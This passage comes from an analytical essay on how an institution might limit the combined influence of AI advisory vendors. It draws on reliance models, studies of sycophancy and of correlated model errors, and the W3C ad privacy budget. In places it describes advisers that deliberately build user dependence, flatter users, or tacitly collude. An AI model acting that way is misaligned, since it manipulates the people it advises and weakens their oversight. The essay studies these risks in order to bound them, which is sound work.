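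Oberman also proves that a limit based only on reliance at deployment guarantees little about later losses. Whatever the starting level of reliance, a sufficiently patient adviser can eventually cause a loss greater than the authority is willing to accept, as long as that accepted loss is short of the maximum.

Limits on the likelihood ratio of messages do not have this weakness, although this is an inference and not one of Oberman's results. If vendor B's baseline policy gives plain answers, flattering wording departs from the baseline and uses some of the budget, even when the recommendation is the same. Any later effect of the flattery on decisions is post-processing of messages the accountant has already counted. However, the total for a year of messages could easily be too large to offer much protection, and it would not count any reliance that the baseline advice would have built anyway.

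### What caps and resets can do

A cap keeps r at or below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. It has to come from outside. For instance, an authority could hide the advice from officials in a random 70% of decisions, which would keep r at or below 30%. Oberman warns that even then, the people who set a cap may themselves rely on AI.

If each decision stands alone, a 5% cap on reliance limits the average loss to 5% of the decisions' value, even if following the advice loses a decision's full value. The guarantee is much weaker if decisions have lasting consequences, because small effects then accumulate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the same cap guarantees only that the loss will not exceed half the maximum total value. A cap also leaves the adviser with an incentive to increase reliance up to the permitted level.

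A periodic reset returns r to a low level every so many rounds. If the sessions between resets are short enough, this removes the incentive to build reliance, but it doesn't prevent an adviser with some other motive from building it. In the worked example, r could reach 13% by the last round of a 15-round session. With messages ten times as effective (η = 0.1), it could reach 77%.

A real reset might not lower r at all. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but a vendor can erase only its own product's memory, not the staff's habit of following advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Even participants whose chatbot kept no information between sessions became more willing to accept and act on its advice as the days went on.

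Neither safeguard reverses earlier decisions. Oberman shows this with a two-state example in which the person stays in a good state unless the adviser moves them to a bad one, which they can never leave. For the health authority, the irreversible step might be closing a rural clinic. Suppose the authority would never close the clinic on its own, but a vendor recommends closure at every monthly meeting and the cap on r is 5%. The chance that the clinic is still open is 49% after 14 meetings (0.95¹⁴) and less than 5% after five years, even though the vendor never exceeds the cap. A reset after the closure would make officials more independent but would not reopen the clinic.

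### What the model leaves out

The model has a single adviser and counts only compliance as influence. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found another kind of influence at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI tool showed clinicians a red alert when it detected a serious problem in their notes or decisions. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who never saw them. Clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid the errors in advance. The AI was still influencing their work, but the model would treat the improved decisions as the clinicians' own.

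Oberman also assumes that the person's goals stay fixed. An adviser that gradually persuaded officials to care more about price and less about accuracy could change their decisions without raising r. Oberman assumes that the person's unaided ability stays fixed too, but acknowledges that it can decline with disuse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. A reset that made a person independent again would not bring back the skill they had lost.

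Finally, reliance in the model depends on how messages build dependence, not on whether the advice is right. This suits a worst-case guarantee, but real users notice some mistakes. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. One said that finding an AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things.

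### Does deference to AI grow with use?

Most trials cannot be used to answer this question. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They describe three ways behaviour might change. Users may accept advice more and more automatically, which is the only one of the three changes that clearly fits Oberman's rule. Users may also tire of alerts and ignore them, or learn when the advice deserves trust.

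The best evidence that some messages build more reliance than others comes from a three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). The researchers gave some of the 1,364 participants a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees, and others a neutral one. People normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI. The shift appeared early and persisted, which fits an initial jump better than steady growth. This measure covers only whom people wanted to ask for advice, not whose advice they followed.

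Akbulut and colleagues found that participants' reported willingness to follow the chatbot's advice rose slightly but steadily, by 0.08 standard deviations per session, or about a third of a standard deviation from the first session to the fifth. Giving the chatbot a memory or a profile of the user did not make people accept more of the impossible suggestions in a final test. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from other features of taking part for five days.

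Reliance grew much faster at Penda, because of changes Penda made rather than anything the AI told clinicians. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. In later interviews, reported in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians described early fear and scepticism that gave way to trust. They also made fewer errors with the tool, so the extra reliance seems to have been useful. But an institution can therefore raise r through its own management, which a limit on vendors' messages would not restrict.

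Among software developers, the evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, showing that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own text, adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when necessary. Some of the extra trust may also be justified, since Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that long-term users of its Claude assistant attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses.

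Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong, and told them after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. The clinicians' trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole sequence, though only one of the two sets of cases showed a decline. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Asking staff how much they trust a vendor is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its recommendations.

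The difference in feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Choudhury and colleagues' participants discovered every error immediately, whereas a health authority may not learn for years, if ever, that it bought the wrong monitors, so its staff would see few failures to make them more cautious. But even immediate feedback might not be enough, since *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time although they recognised its imperfections.

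The authority could measure how reliance grows by introducing a vendor to different teams in different months. Wang and Baiocchi define a habituation effect as the difference in results, at a given time, between people who have had assistance all along and people receiving it for the first time. If teams that had used vendor A for a year followed 40% of its recommendations and new teams followed 25% on similar decisions, the habituation effect would be 15 percentage points.

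### When several vendors build reliance

No published work extends Oberman's model to several vendors, so the following is an inference from its equations. The result depends on whether staff rely on AI in general or on particular vendors.

If reliance is general, all the vendors' messages raise the same r. Suppose each of three vendors sends one message per round with η = 0.01, and disuse lowers r by 1% per round. One vendor alone would bring r to 50%, but three bring it to 75%. If vendor A wipes its product's memory, r stays where it is, because the staff still have the habit and the other two vendors maintain it. Vendor A also still has an incentive to build reliance. In Oberman's example without fading, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 and earned only 0.097 in a 15-round session because the reset erased its effect. If the effect outlasts the reset, the message earns 0.19. However,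 each vendor also benefits from the habit the others build, so it has less reason to build that habit itself.

If reliance is specific to each vendor, the vendors compete for the decisions that staff still make on their own. Suppose each decision follows at most one vendor. In each round, every vendor gains 1% of the decisions that follow no vendor and loses 1% of its existing share. The shares eventually settle at these levels:

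| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Only vendor A has a cap, at 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Each vendor has a cap of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The cap on vendor A reduces A's share by 15 percentage points but the total by only 5, because vendors B and C take most of what A loses.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Oberman notes that real trust varies by subject and task. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who often used generative AI elsewhere relied more on its advice in the experiment, though they were no more likely to ask for it. A general habit of relying on AI would produce this result, but people who already trusted AI may simply have used it more.

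One vendor cannot limit the total by restraining itself in either case. With general reliance, vendor A might promise that staff will follow no more than 10% of its recommendations, but vendors B and C could still raise the shared habit to 67% on their own. Vendor A could then keep its promise only by withholding most of its advice. With separate reliance, capping every vendor does limit the total, but that limit rises with the number of vendors. If the authority hires a fourth vendor with the same 10% cap, the maximum rises from 30% to 40%, even though the first three behave as before.

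## When the influence of several vendors adds up, overlaps or cancels

Adding up the vendors' separate limits gives the largest total that their influence could reach. The actual total depends on whether they push the same decisions in the same direction. Suppose each of k vendors typically shifts a monitor's score by s points, up on some decisions and down on others. The typical combined shift is then:

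s × √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

"Typical" here means the root mean square. The symbol ρ is the average correlation between two vendors' shifts, measured around zero so that a steady lean in one direction also counts. For three vendors that each typically shift the score by 2 points, the formula gives:

| Correlation between shifts (ρ) | Typical combined shift |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical shifts) | 6 points |
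| 0.5 | 4.9 points |
| 0 (unrelated shifts) | 3.5 points |
| −0.5 (shifts that cancel out) | 0 points |

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The closest evidence on ρ comes from tests of whether different models make the same mistakes, since a mistake is a departure from a baseline of competent advice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

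| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Extra agreement if both have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 13.5 points |

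Some of the agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But accurate models' mistakes were also more alike than weak models' mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. An institution that uses the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference.

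Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the average to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

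Shared errors affect an institution only if its staff adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such adoption on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He first gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between the models. This measure exaggerates the overlap because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the answers were yes, two programs that independently picked forecasts at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

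Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the forecasters had closed only about 2% of the gap between their forecasts and the models', and the result was consistent with anything from −3% to 7%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Officials who choose a vendor because it knows more than they do are probably easier to influence.

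The models may also have learned some of their errors from people. The human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' across five topics, but five topics are too few to establish this. If the health authority's baseline is its own staff's work, a mistake the staff would have made anyway does not count as influence, no matter how many vendors repeat it.

### What nine similar advisers are worth

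Statisticians express overlap as an effective number of independent advisers. If n advisers make errors of similar size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine advisers with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent advisers is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 / 5.8, or about 1.55. Hiring more of them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

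In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about how two sentences were related, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

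The effective number measures evidence, and using it to discount an influence budget would be a mistake, because overlap strengthens the vendors' combined push even as it makes their agreement less informative. Suppose nine vendors each typically shift a score by 2 points. If the shifts are unrelated, the typical total is 6 points. With a correlation of 0.6, it rises to 14.4, which is fairly close to the plain sum of 18. An accountant that counted the nine vendors as 1.55 would record only 3.1 points.

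Officials who do not know about the overlap may also trust the agreement too much. Suppose an official is undecided about a monitor, and three vendors, each right 80% of the time, all recommend it. If their errors are independent, the odds that the monitor is the right choice are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three pass on one model's answer, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

### Two vendors that resell one model

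Vendors do not always reveal whose model they use. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Whether an accountant should count two such vendors once or twice depends on what they do. Suppose vendors A and B resell the same model, and each has a limit of 0.1 in total variation distance:

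- If both pass on the same stored answer to the same question, the second copy changes nothing, and the total is 0.1.
- If each generates its own answer, either one could depart from the baseline, and the total can reach 0.19.
- If vendor A summarises the evidence and vendor B drafts the specification, a lean in the model towards one manufacturer affects the purchase twice. The accountant has to add the two shifts in full.

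Separate limits for each vendor also let a developer gain influence by selling its model through more vendors. With a limit of ε = 0.5 per vendor, a model that reaches the authority through two vendors has a combined limit of 1.0. The authority could avoid this by setting one limit for all products based on the same model and counting all their messages towards it.

The institution would then need to know which products share a model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a method that uses only the models' answers. A compression program can shrink two texts more when they share patterns, so the size of the combined file indicates how similar they are. Across 38 models, pairs with more similar text also tended to make more of the same mistakes on unrelated tests. The rank correlation between textual distance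 and shared failure was modest, at about −0.22, so the institution could use the method to help decide which vendors to question, but not to prove that they share a model.

Similar text can also accompany different advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seem to standardise the style of programs but leave approaches to problems diverse. Two products that share a model family are not necessarily identical either. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

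### When competing biases cancel

Biases that favour different products can offset each other. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied when a user of several biased AI systems can do as well as with one that fully shares the user's goals. In their example, a doctor consults AI advisers that each belong to a different drug company. Each adviser's goals include both good treatment and sales of its owner's drugs.

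The health authority would be in the same position if each of its three vendors had a partnership with a different monitor manufacturer. In this example, each vendor adds 0.3 to the value of its partner's monitor:

| | Value to the authority | To vendor A | To vendor B | To vendor C | Vendors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's partner's monitor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B's partner's monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
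| C's partner's monitor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each vendor ranks its own partner's monitor first. But the average of the vendors' values is exactly 0.1 above the authority's own value for every monitor, so it ranks the monitors in the right order.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the vendors' values Uᵢ, plus a constant c, stays within a small gap g of the user's values u, whatever the decision and the circumstances:

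|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ g

The weights wᵢ cannot be negative and must sum to 1. In the example, each weight is one-third, c is −0.1 and g is zero.

The model then works as follows:

1. Each vendor commits to a rule for how its product will respond in any conversation.
2. The user learns all the rules, questions the vendors in the most useful way and makes the best decision it can.
3. The vendors' rules are in equilibrium if none of them could gain by changing its own rule alone.

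Collina and colleagues proved that, in every equilibrium, the user loses at most 2g compared with having a perfectly aligned vendor. This holds if such a vendor could lead the user to the best decision that everyone's information allows. If any one vendor switched to the most helpful rule possible, the user would make that decision. In equilibrium no vendor gains from switching, so the weighted average of the vendors' gains is zero or less. That average is within 2g of the user's own gain, so the user would gain at most 2g.

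The commitment assumption is hard to meet because the authority doesn't know its vendors' rules in advance, and vendors can update their products after it has learned to use them. A second version of the model is closer to procurement, since the user tests all the vendors and then works only with the best one. Collina and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for that version.

Vendors usually serve many customers, which can undermine the guarantee. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. If vendors can offer each user a different version of their product, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned vendor that has only the information all the vendors share. This result requires a version of the averaging condition to hold for each user separately. If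 each vendor must offer everyone the same version, there can be an equilibrium in which the products reveal almost nothing useful. For example, a vendor might withhold a comparison of monitors from the authority because another customer would use it in a way the vendor dislikes.

### When all the vendors want the same thing

The averaging condition fails if the vendors share a commercial interest. Suppose all three sell software that uses data from internet-connected monitors. A conventional monitor is worth 0.6 to the authority and a connected one 0.5, but every vendor adds 0.2 to the connected monitor's value. Any weighted average of the vendors' values then gives the connected monitor 0.7 and the conventional one 0.6. Removing the shared bias would require a negative weight, which the condition rules out.

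The smallest possible gap g is now 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2. The authority would lose only 0.1 by buying the wrong monitor, so the guarantee is useless here. More vendors with the same interest would not help, but a vendor that added 0.2 to the conventional monitor's value would, because averaging its values equally with any other vendor's restores the correct order.

The authority could still get good advice from vendors with a shared interest. If two of them disclose everything, neither can hide anything by changing its own rule, so full disclosure is also an equilibrium, although the theorem no longer rules out worse ones.

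At worst, the vendors might behave like a single adviser. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyses an adviser who knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants the user to answer yes as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves the user with no more correct answers than guessing without advice. If the answers are related, the user may gain, but never by more than half.

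Vendors can reach such an outcome without conspiring. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes coordination that arises from aligned incentives without any agreement, which competition law has difficulty addressing. Competition may even create a shared bias. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned. If officials reward confident, persuasive advice, every vendor has a reason to provide more of it.

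### Second opinions from a personal assistant

Staff may also check official advice with their own AI assistant, perhaps without their employer's knowledge. Liu and Sinchaisri modeled this situation mathematically. In their model, an official adviser wants a decision to reach a certain target. The adviser can predict what the personal assistant will say, for example by asking the same assistant, but does not know whether a given person will consult it.

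Suppose the authority's official adviser wants staff to give a monitor 60 points, while the assistant suggests 30. Staff who consult only the adviser follow its recommendation, and staff who consult both take the average. The adviser's best recommendation, and how far decisions then typically miss the target, depend on how many staff use the assistant:

| Staff who use the assistant | Adviser's recommendation | Typical miss |
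|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 points |
| 10% | 61 | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 66 | 9.5 points |
| 67% | 70 | 10 points |
| 90% | 81 | 7.9 points |
| 100% | 90 | 0 points |

If everyone uses the assistant, the adviser recommends 90, and the average of 90 and 30 is 60. If two-thirds use it, the adviser's best recommendation is 70. Staff then give 70 points without the assistant and 50 with it. In general, the loss peaks when the share of staff using the assistant is 1 − 1/(t + 2), where t is the weight people give the assistant divided by the weight they give everything else. In this example, t is 1.

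Whether the adviser's target serves the institution or only the adviser, the cancellation at 100% is fragile. Two departures of 30 points net to zero, but if the assistant became unavailable for a day, staff would follow the official recommendation and give the monitor 90 points.

A personal assistant may also be a poor source of independent opinions if it uses the same model as the official adviser. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from a copy of themselves. The models still matched their copies 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people under the same incentive. Pairs of different models matched less often, but still more often than people did.

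### The case that monoculture is less harmful

Algorithmic monoculture means that everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that most objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem. They mainly discuss hiring, where critics fear that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job.

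Kim and colleagues found some support for this fear in a simulation with 20 employers. Each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with the 0.3% that independent rankings would produce. Hedden and Raghavan respond that what matters is who gets a job, and that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one. Likewise, two of the three manufacturers will lose the monitor contract whichever models the vendors use, though the choice of models can still affect which two lose.

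Another objection is that several algorithms together provide more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but note that a single system could average the separate algorithms' estimates. In their simulations, employers who shared such a system hired slightly better candidates than employers with separate algorithms, and both did better than employers who shared one ordinary algorithm. The simulated errors were independent, so real models would gain less from averaging. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can make bias easier to find, which would also help someone trying to measure influence.

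They consider a lack of exploration the most compelling objection. Suppose a new monitor is the better product but happens to perform badly in its first few uses. If every vendor learns from the same record, all of them may stop recommending it, and the authority will never discover that it was better. In simulated choices between two options, groups with separate records identified the better option more often than one group with a shared record.

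These arguments concern decision quality, which is only part of what an influence budget is for. Even if a single model makes good decisions on average, its developer can change many of them at once.

### When to discount the plain sum

Adding up each vendor's separate influence overstates their combined influence when vendors repeat the same answer, when the shifts they cause are unrelated or in opposite directions, or when staff divide their attention among them. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people who also consult a personal assistant give the official recommendation less weight.

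Counting a repeated answer once is safe if the accountant can confirm that both vendors gave the same answer to the same question from a single source. The other discounts depend on conditions that can change. In the personal assistant example, the official recommendation had half weight for staff who used the assistant and full weight for those who did not. If an authority set its limits using the lower weight, the influence could exceed them as soon as staff stopped using the assistant. Similarly, if vendor B switches to the model behind vendor A, their shifts may suddenly become closely correlated, even though neither vendor has exceeded its own limit.

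Vendors can also share a strong bias even when their average correlation is low. Suppose three vendors' shifts are unrelated on 99% of decisions, typically 2 points each, but all three add 10 points to the same bidder on the 1% that concern data contracts. The overall correlation is only 0.2, and the formula for the typical combined shift gives 4.6 points. On data contracts the true total is 30 points, and the accountant would find this only by adding up the largest shift each vendor can make. In a related result, Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of models shared a weakness, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

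Subtracting opposing influences is even riskier. If vendor A adds 6 points to a monitor's score and vendor C removes 6, the net total is zero, and it stays zero if both influences grow equally. If the institution lost either vendor, the other's full effect would remain. Opposite shifts on different decisions do not cancel at all, because paying too much for a monitor does not make up for understaffing a clinic.

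The authority could therefore apply its limit to the sum of the shifts' sizes, ignoring direction, and separately report its best estimate of the actual total. This limit would sometimes block useful advice, especially when there are many vendors whose shifts really are unrelated. With nine unrelated shifts of 2 points each, the authority would have to allow for 18 points, although the typical total would be only 6.

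## A shared budget kept on the user's device

The closest technical precedent for keeping one total across several vendors comes from web advertising. Under W3C's draft Attribution standard, competing advertisers request statistics about the same people, and each person's browser keeps the total, so no advertiser needs to know what the others have requested.

### How the browser measures an ad

Advertisers want to know which ads lead to sales. People usually see an ad on one site and buy on another, so advertising companies have connected the two by tracking people across the web. W3C's draft has the browser make the connection instead. Suppose someone sees a shoe shop's ad on a news site and buys a pair two weeks later:

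1. The news site asks the browser to save an impression, which is a record that the site showed the ad. The record stays on the device.
2. When the person buys the shoes, the shop asks the browser for a report on the conversion, the industry's word for a sale or other result an advertiser wants.
3. The browser looks for matching impressions, checks that enough privacy budget is left, deducts the cost and gives the shop an encrypted report.
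4. The shop sends the reports from many customers to an aggregation service. The service adds them up, adds random noise and returns totals, such as the number of sales that followed ads on each site.

If the browser finds no matching ad or has too little budget left, it sends a report containing only zeros. The shop cannot read the report, so it never learns which customers' reports contained only zeros. Browsers also send zeros for people who switch the system off.

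The browser keeps the budget, but the aggregation service adds the noise, so each report must come with the amount of budget it used. *DAP Extensions for Attribution* (Thomson, 2026) describes a way to attach that amount to the report. The service must also reject any report it has already counted. Otherwise a shop could submit the same reports repeatedly and average away the noise, as the employer could with the health insurer's answers. In the draft's current design, two independent operators run the service together, and individual reports stay secret as long as at least one operator is honest.

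### Weekly budgets and individual charges

The browser sets a separate budget for the impressions saved in each week, or epoch. A sale draws on the budgets of the weeks in which the person saw the ads, regardless of when the sale takes place. W3C calls the choice of a week largely arbitrary. A longer epoch would give sites a larger budget at any one time without speeding up the overall loss of privacy, but a site that used up its budget would have to wait longer for a new one. Each browser starts its week at a random hour so that the errors caused by empty budgets average out across users.

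When someone clears their browsing history, the browser also deletes its record of how much of its budget each site has used, so it stops measuring ads from the affected weeks. Otherwise, a site could use up its budget just before the deletion and then use it again. The accounts also depend on the device's clock. In *WG New Spec* (2026), the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), Martin Thomson, one of the draft's editors, notes that a clock running seven times too fast would renew the weekly budget every day.

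The guarantee covers one browser's impressions for one week. By the sum rule, a year of weekly budgets could add up to 52 times the weekly limit, and someone who uses both a phone and a laptop has two sets of budgets.

Ordinary differential privacy charges everyone in the data for every question, because anyone might have contributed to the answer. A browser can be more precise because it knows what its own user saw and bought. Tholoniat and colleagues introduced this individual accounting for ads in 2024, in a system called Cookie Monster. A week with no relevant ad costs nothing. For any other week, the charge is at most:

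(value / maximum value) × ε

The value is what the shop assigns to this sale, and the maximum is the most it assigns to any sale in the same total. If a report is requested with ε = 0.2 for a sale valued at 75 out of a possible 150, the browser deducts 0.1 from the budget. This saves a lot of budget, because many people who see an ad never buy and many buyers never saw one. But the remaining budget now depends on what the person did, so the browser has to keep it secret.

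### How false identities can empty a shared budget

The draft's global budget provides a guarantee that the sites' separate budgets cannot, but it is easier to attack. Anyone can register a domain name and use the system, so one person can appear as many independent sites, which security researchers call Sybil identities.

If the global budget is eight times as large as each site's own, one person who controls eight domain names can use it up, possibly during a single visit. The user's privacy is still protected, but the device sends honest shops only zeros for the rest of that week's data, so their totals come out too low.

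*Big Bird* rejects several simple remedies. A limit on the number of requests would block honest sites unnecessarily, since many requests use none of the privacy budget. An attacker could get around an hourly limit on budget use by working slowly. A limit on budget use per click is better, but a site that the same person visits often could still use up the budget.

### Quotas tied to real actions

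The design that Tholoniat and colleagues chose, also called Big Bird, uses a difference between honest measurement and attacks. Honest measurement uses budget only after a person has visited one site, seen an ad there, and then bought something on another. An attacker tries to imitate many such visits with very few real ones. Big Bird adds three limits for each week:

- An impression-site quota limits how much budget can go on reports about the ads that one site showed.
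- A conversion-site quota limits how much can go on reports requested from one shop's pages, whichever company requests them.
- A cap on domains allows each click or similar action to open quotas for only two or three new sites.

The browser measures the two quotas in ε, so a request that causes no privacy loss doesn't use them up. Before including a week's data in a report, the browser checks every budget and quota involved. If all of them have enough left, it deducts the privacy loss from each. If any one is short, it deducts nothing and leaves out that week's data. It handles each week separately because the privacy guarantee would fail if one week's data could determine what happened to another's.

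In the paper's worked example, a person sees an ad on a news site in the first week and another on a blog in the second. They buy shoes in the third. The shoe shop requests one report and an advertising company requests another, each at a charge of 0.1 for each week with a relevant ad. The balances are then:

| | Start | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
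| Advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Global budget | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| News site's impression quota | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Blog's impression quota | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Shoe shop's conversion quota | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Both reports count towards the global budget, which falls from 4 to 3.8. They also count towards the shoe shop's conversion quota, so adding more advertising companies to the shop's pages cannot raise the total used there above 0.75 for any week. The third week's budgets don't change because the person saw no relevant ad that week.

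The quotas make an attack depend on real user activity. In the paper's main tests, the global budget is 8, each conversion quota is 1 and each user action can open quotas for two sites. An attacker therefore needs at least eight names and four separate user actions to empty one device's budget for one epoch. Four actions are not many for a popular site, but the attacker needs them on every device it wants to affect, and registering more names does not reduce the number.

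To choose the size of the global budget, a browser maker estimates how much honest use it has to allow:

global budget = max(N, n × M) × (1 + r) × ε

Here ε is each site's own budget, N is the number of shops that draw on a device's data in one epoch, M is the number of sites whose ads contribute, and n is the number of shops that use ads from the same site. The allowance r is for advertising companies that make their own requests. In the data Tholoniat and colleagues used, the estimates N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4 cover about 85% of devices. With r = 0 and ε = 1, they give a global budget of 8. A budget of 2 would cover the median device, and 32 would cover 99% of devices.

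Even 8 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a likelihood ratio of e^8, or nearly 3,000. If an institution sized its influence budget to fit the vendors it already uses, the budget could likewise block almost nothing and therefore protect very little.

### Tests on real advertising data

Tholoniat and colleagues tested the design on 30 days of traffic from the advertising company Criteo. They reconstructed data for 1.4 million devices, with 4.6 million impressions and 5.6 million conversions, and measured sales for 526 advertisers. They then simulated an attacker with 25 false names and the traffic of the ten busiest sites. One version of the attacker chose names at random for each request. Another knew exactly how much of every quota was left on every device, which a real attacker probably could not know.

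The median errors in the advertisers' statistics were:

| | No attack | Random attacker | All-knowing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Global budget without quotas | 5.2% | about 48% | about 48% |
| Big Bird | 5.2% | 5.4% | 28.6% |

A system with only separate budgets resists this attack because it has no shared budget to empty. Big Bird prevents nearly all the damage from the random attacker and somewhat less than half the damage from the all-knowing one. Allowing only one new site per action keeps the median error at or below 10% even against the all-knowing attacker, but it gives honest sites less flexibility. The error also depends on how much traffic the attacker's sites receive. The all-knowing attacker caused a median error of 10.9% when it controlled the 41st to 50th busiest sites instead of the top ten.

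The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much of the difference between the two attackers. If an attacker's request includes one name with an empty quota, the whole request fails and uses none of the global budget. The rule can also hurt honest shops, because if one ad site has an empty quota, the shop gets no data from any of the others that week.

Quotas can be too small or too large. An impression quota of 0.5 blocked honest reports, which raised the median error to 14% even without an attack. A quota of 5 let the random attacker raise the error to about 20%.

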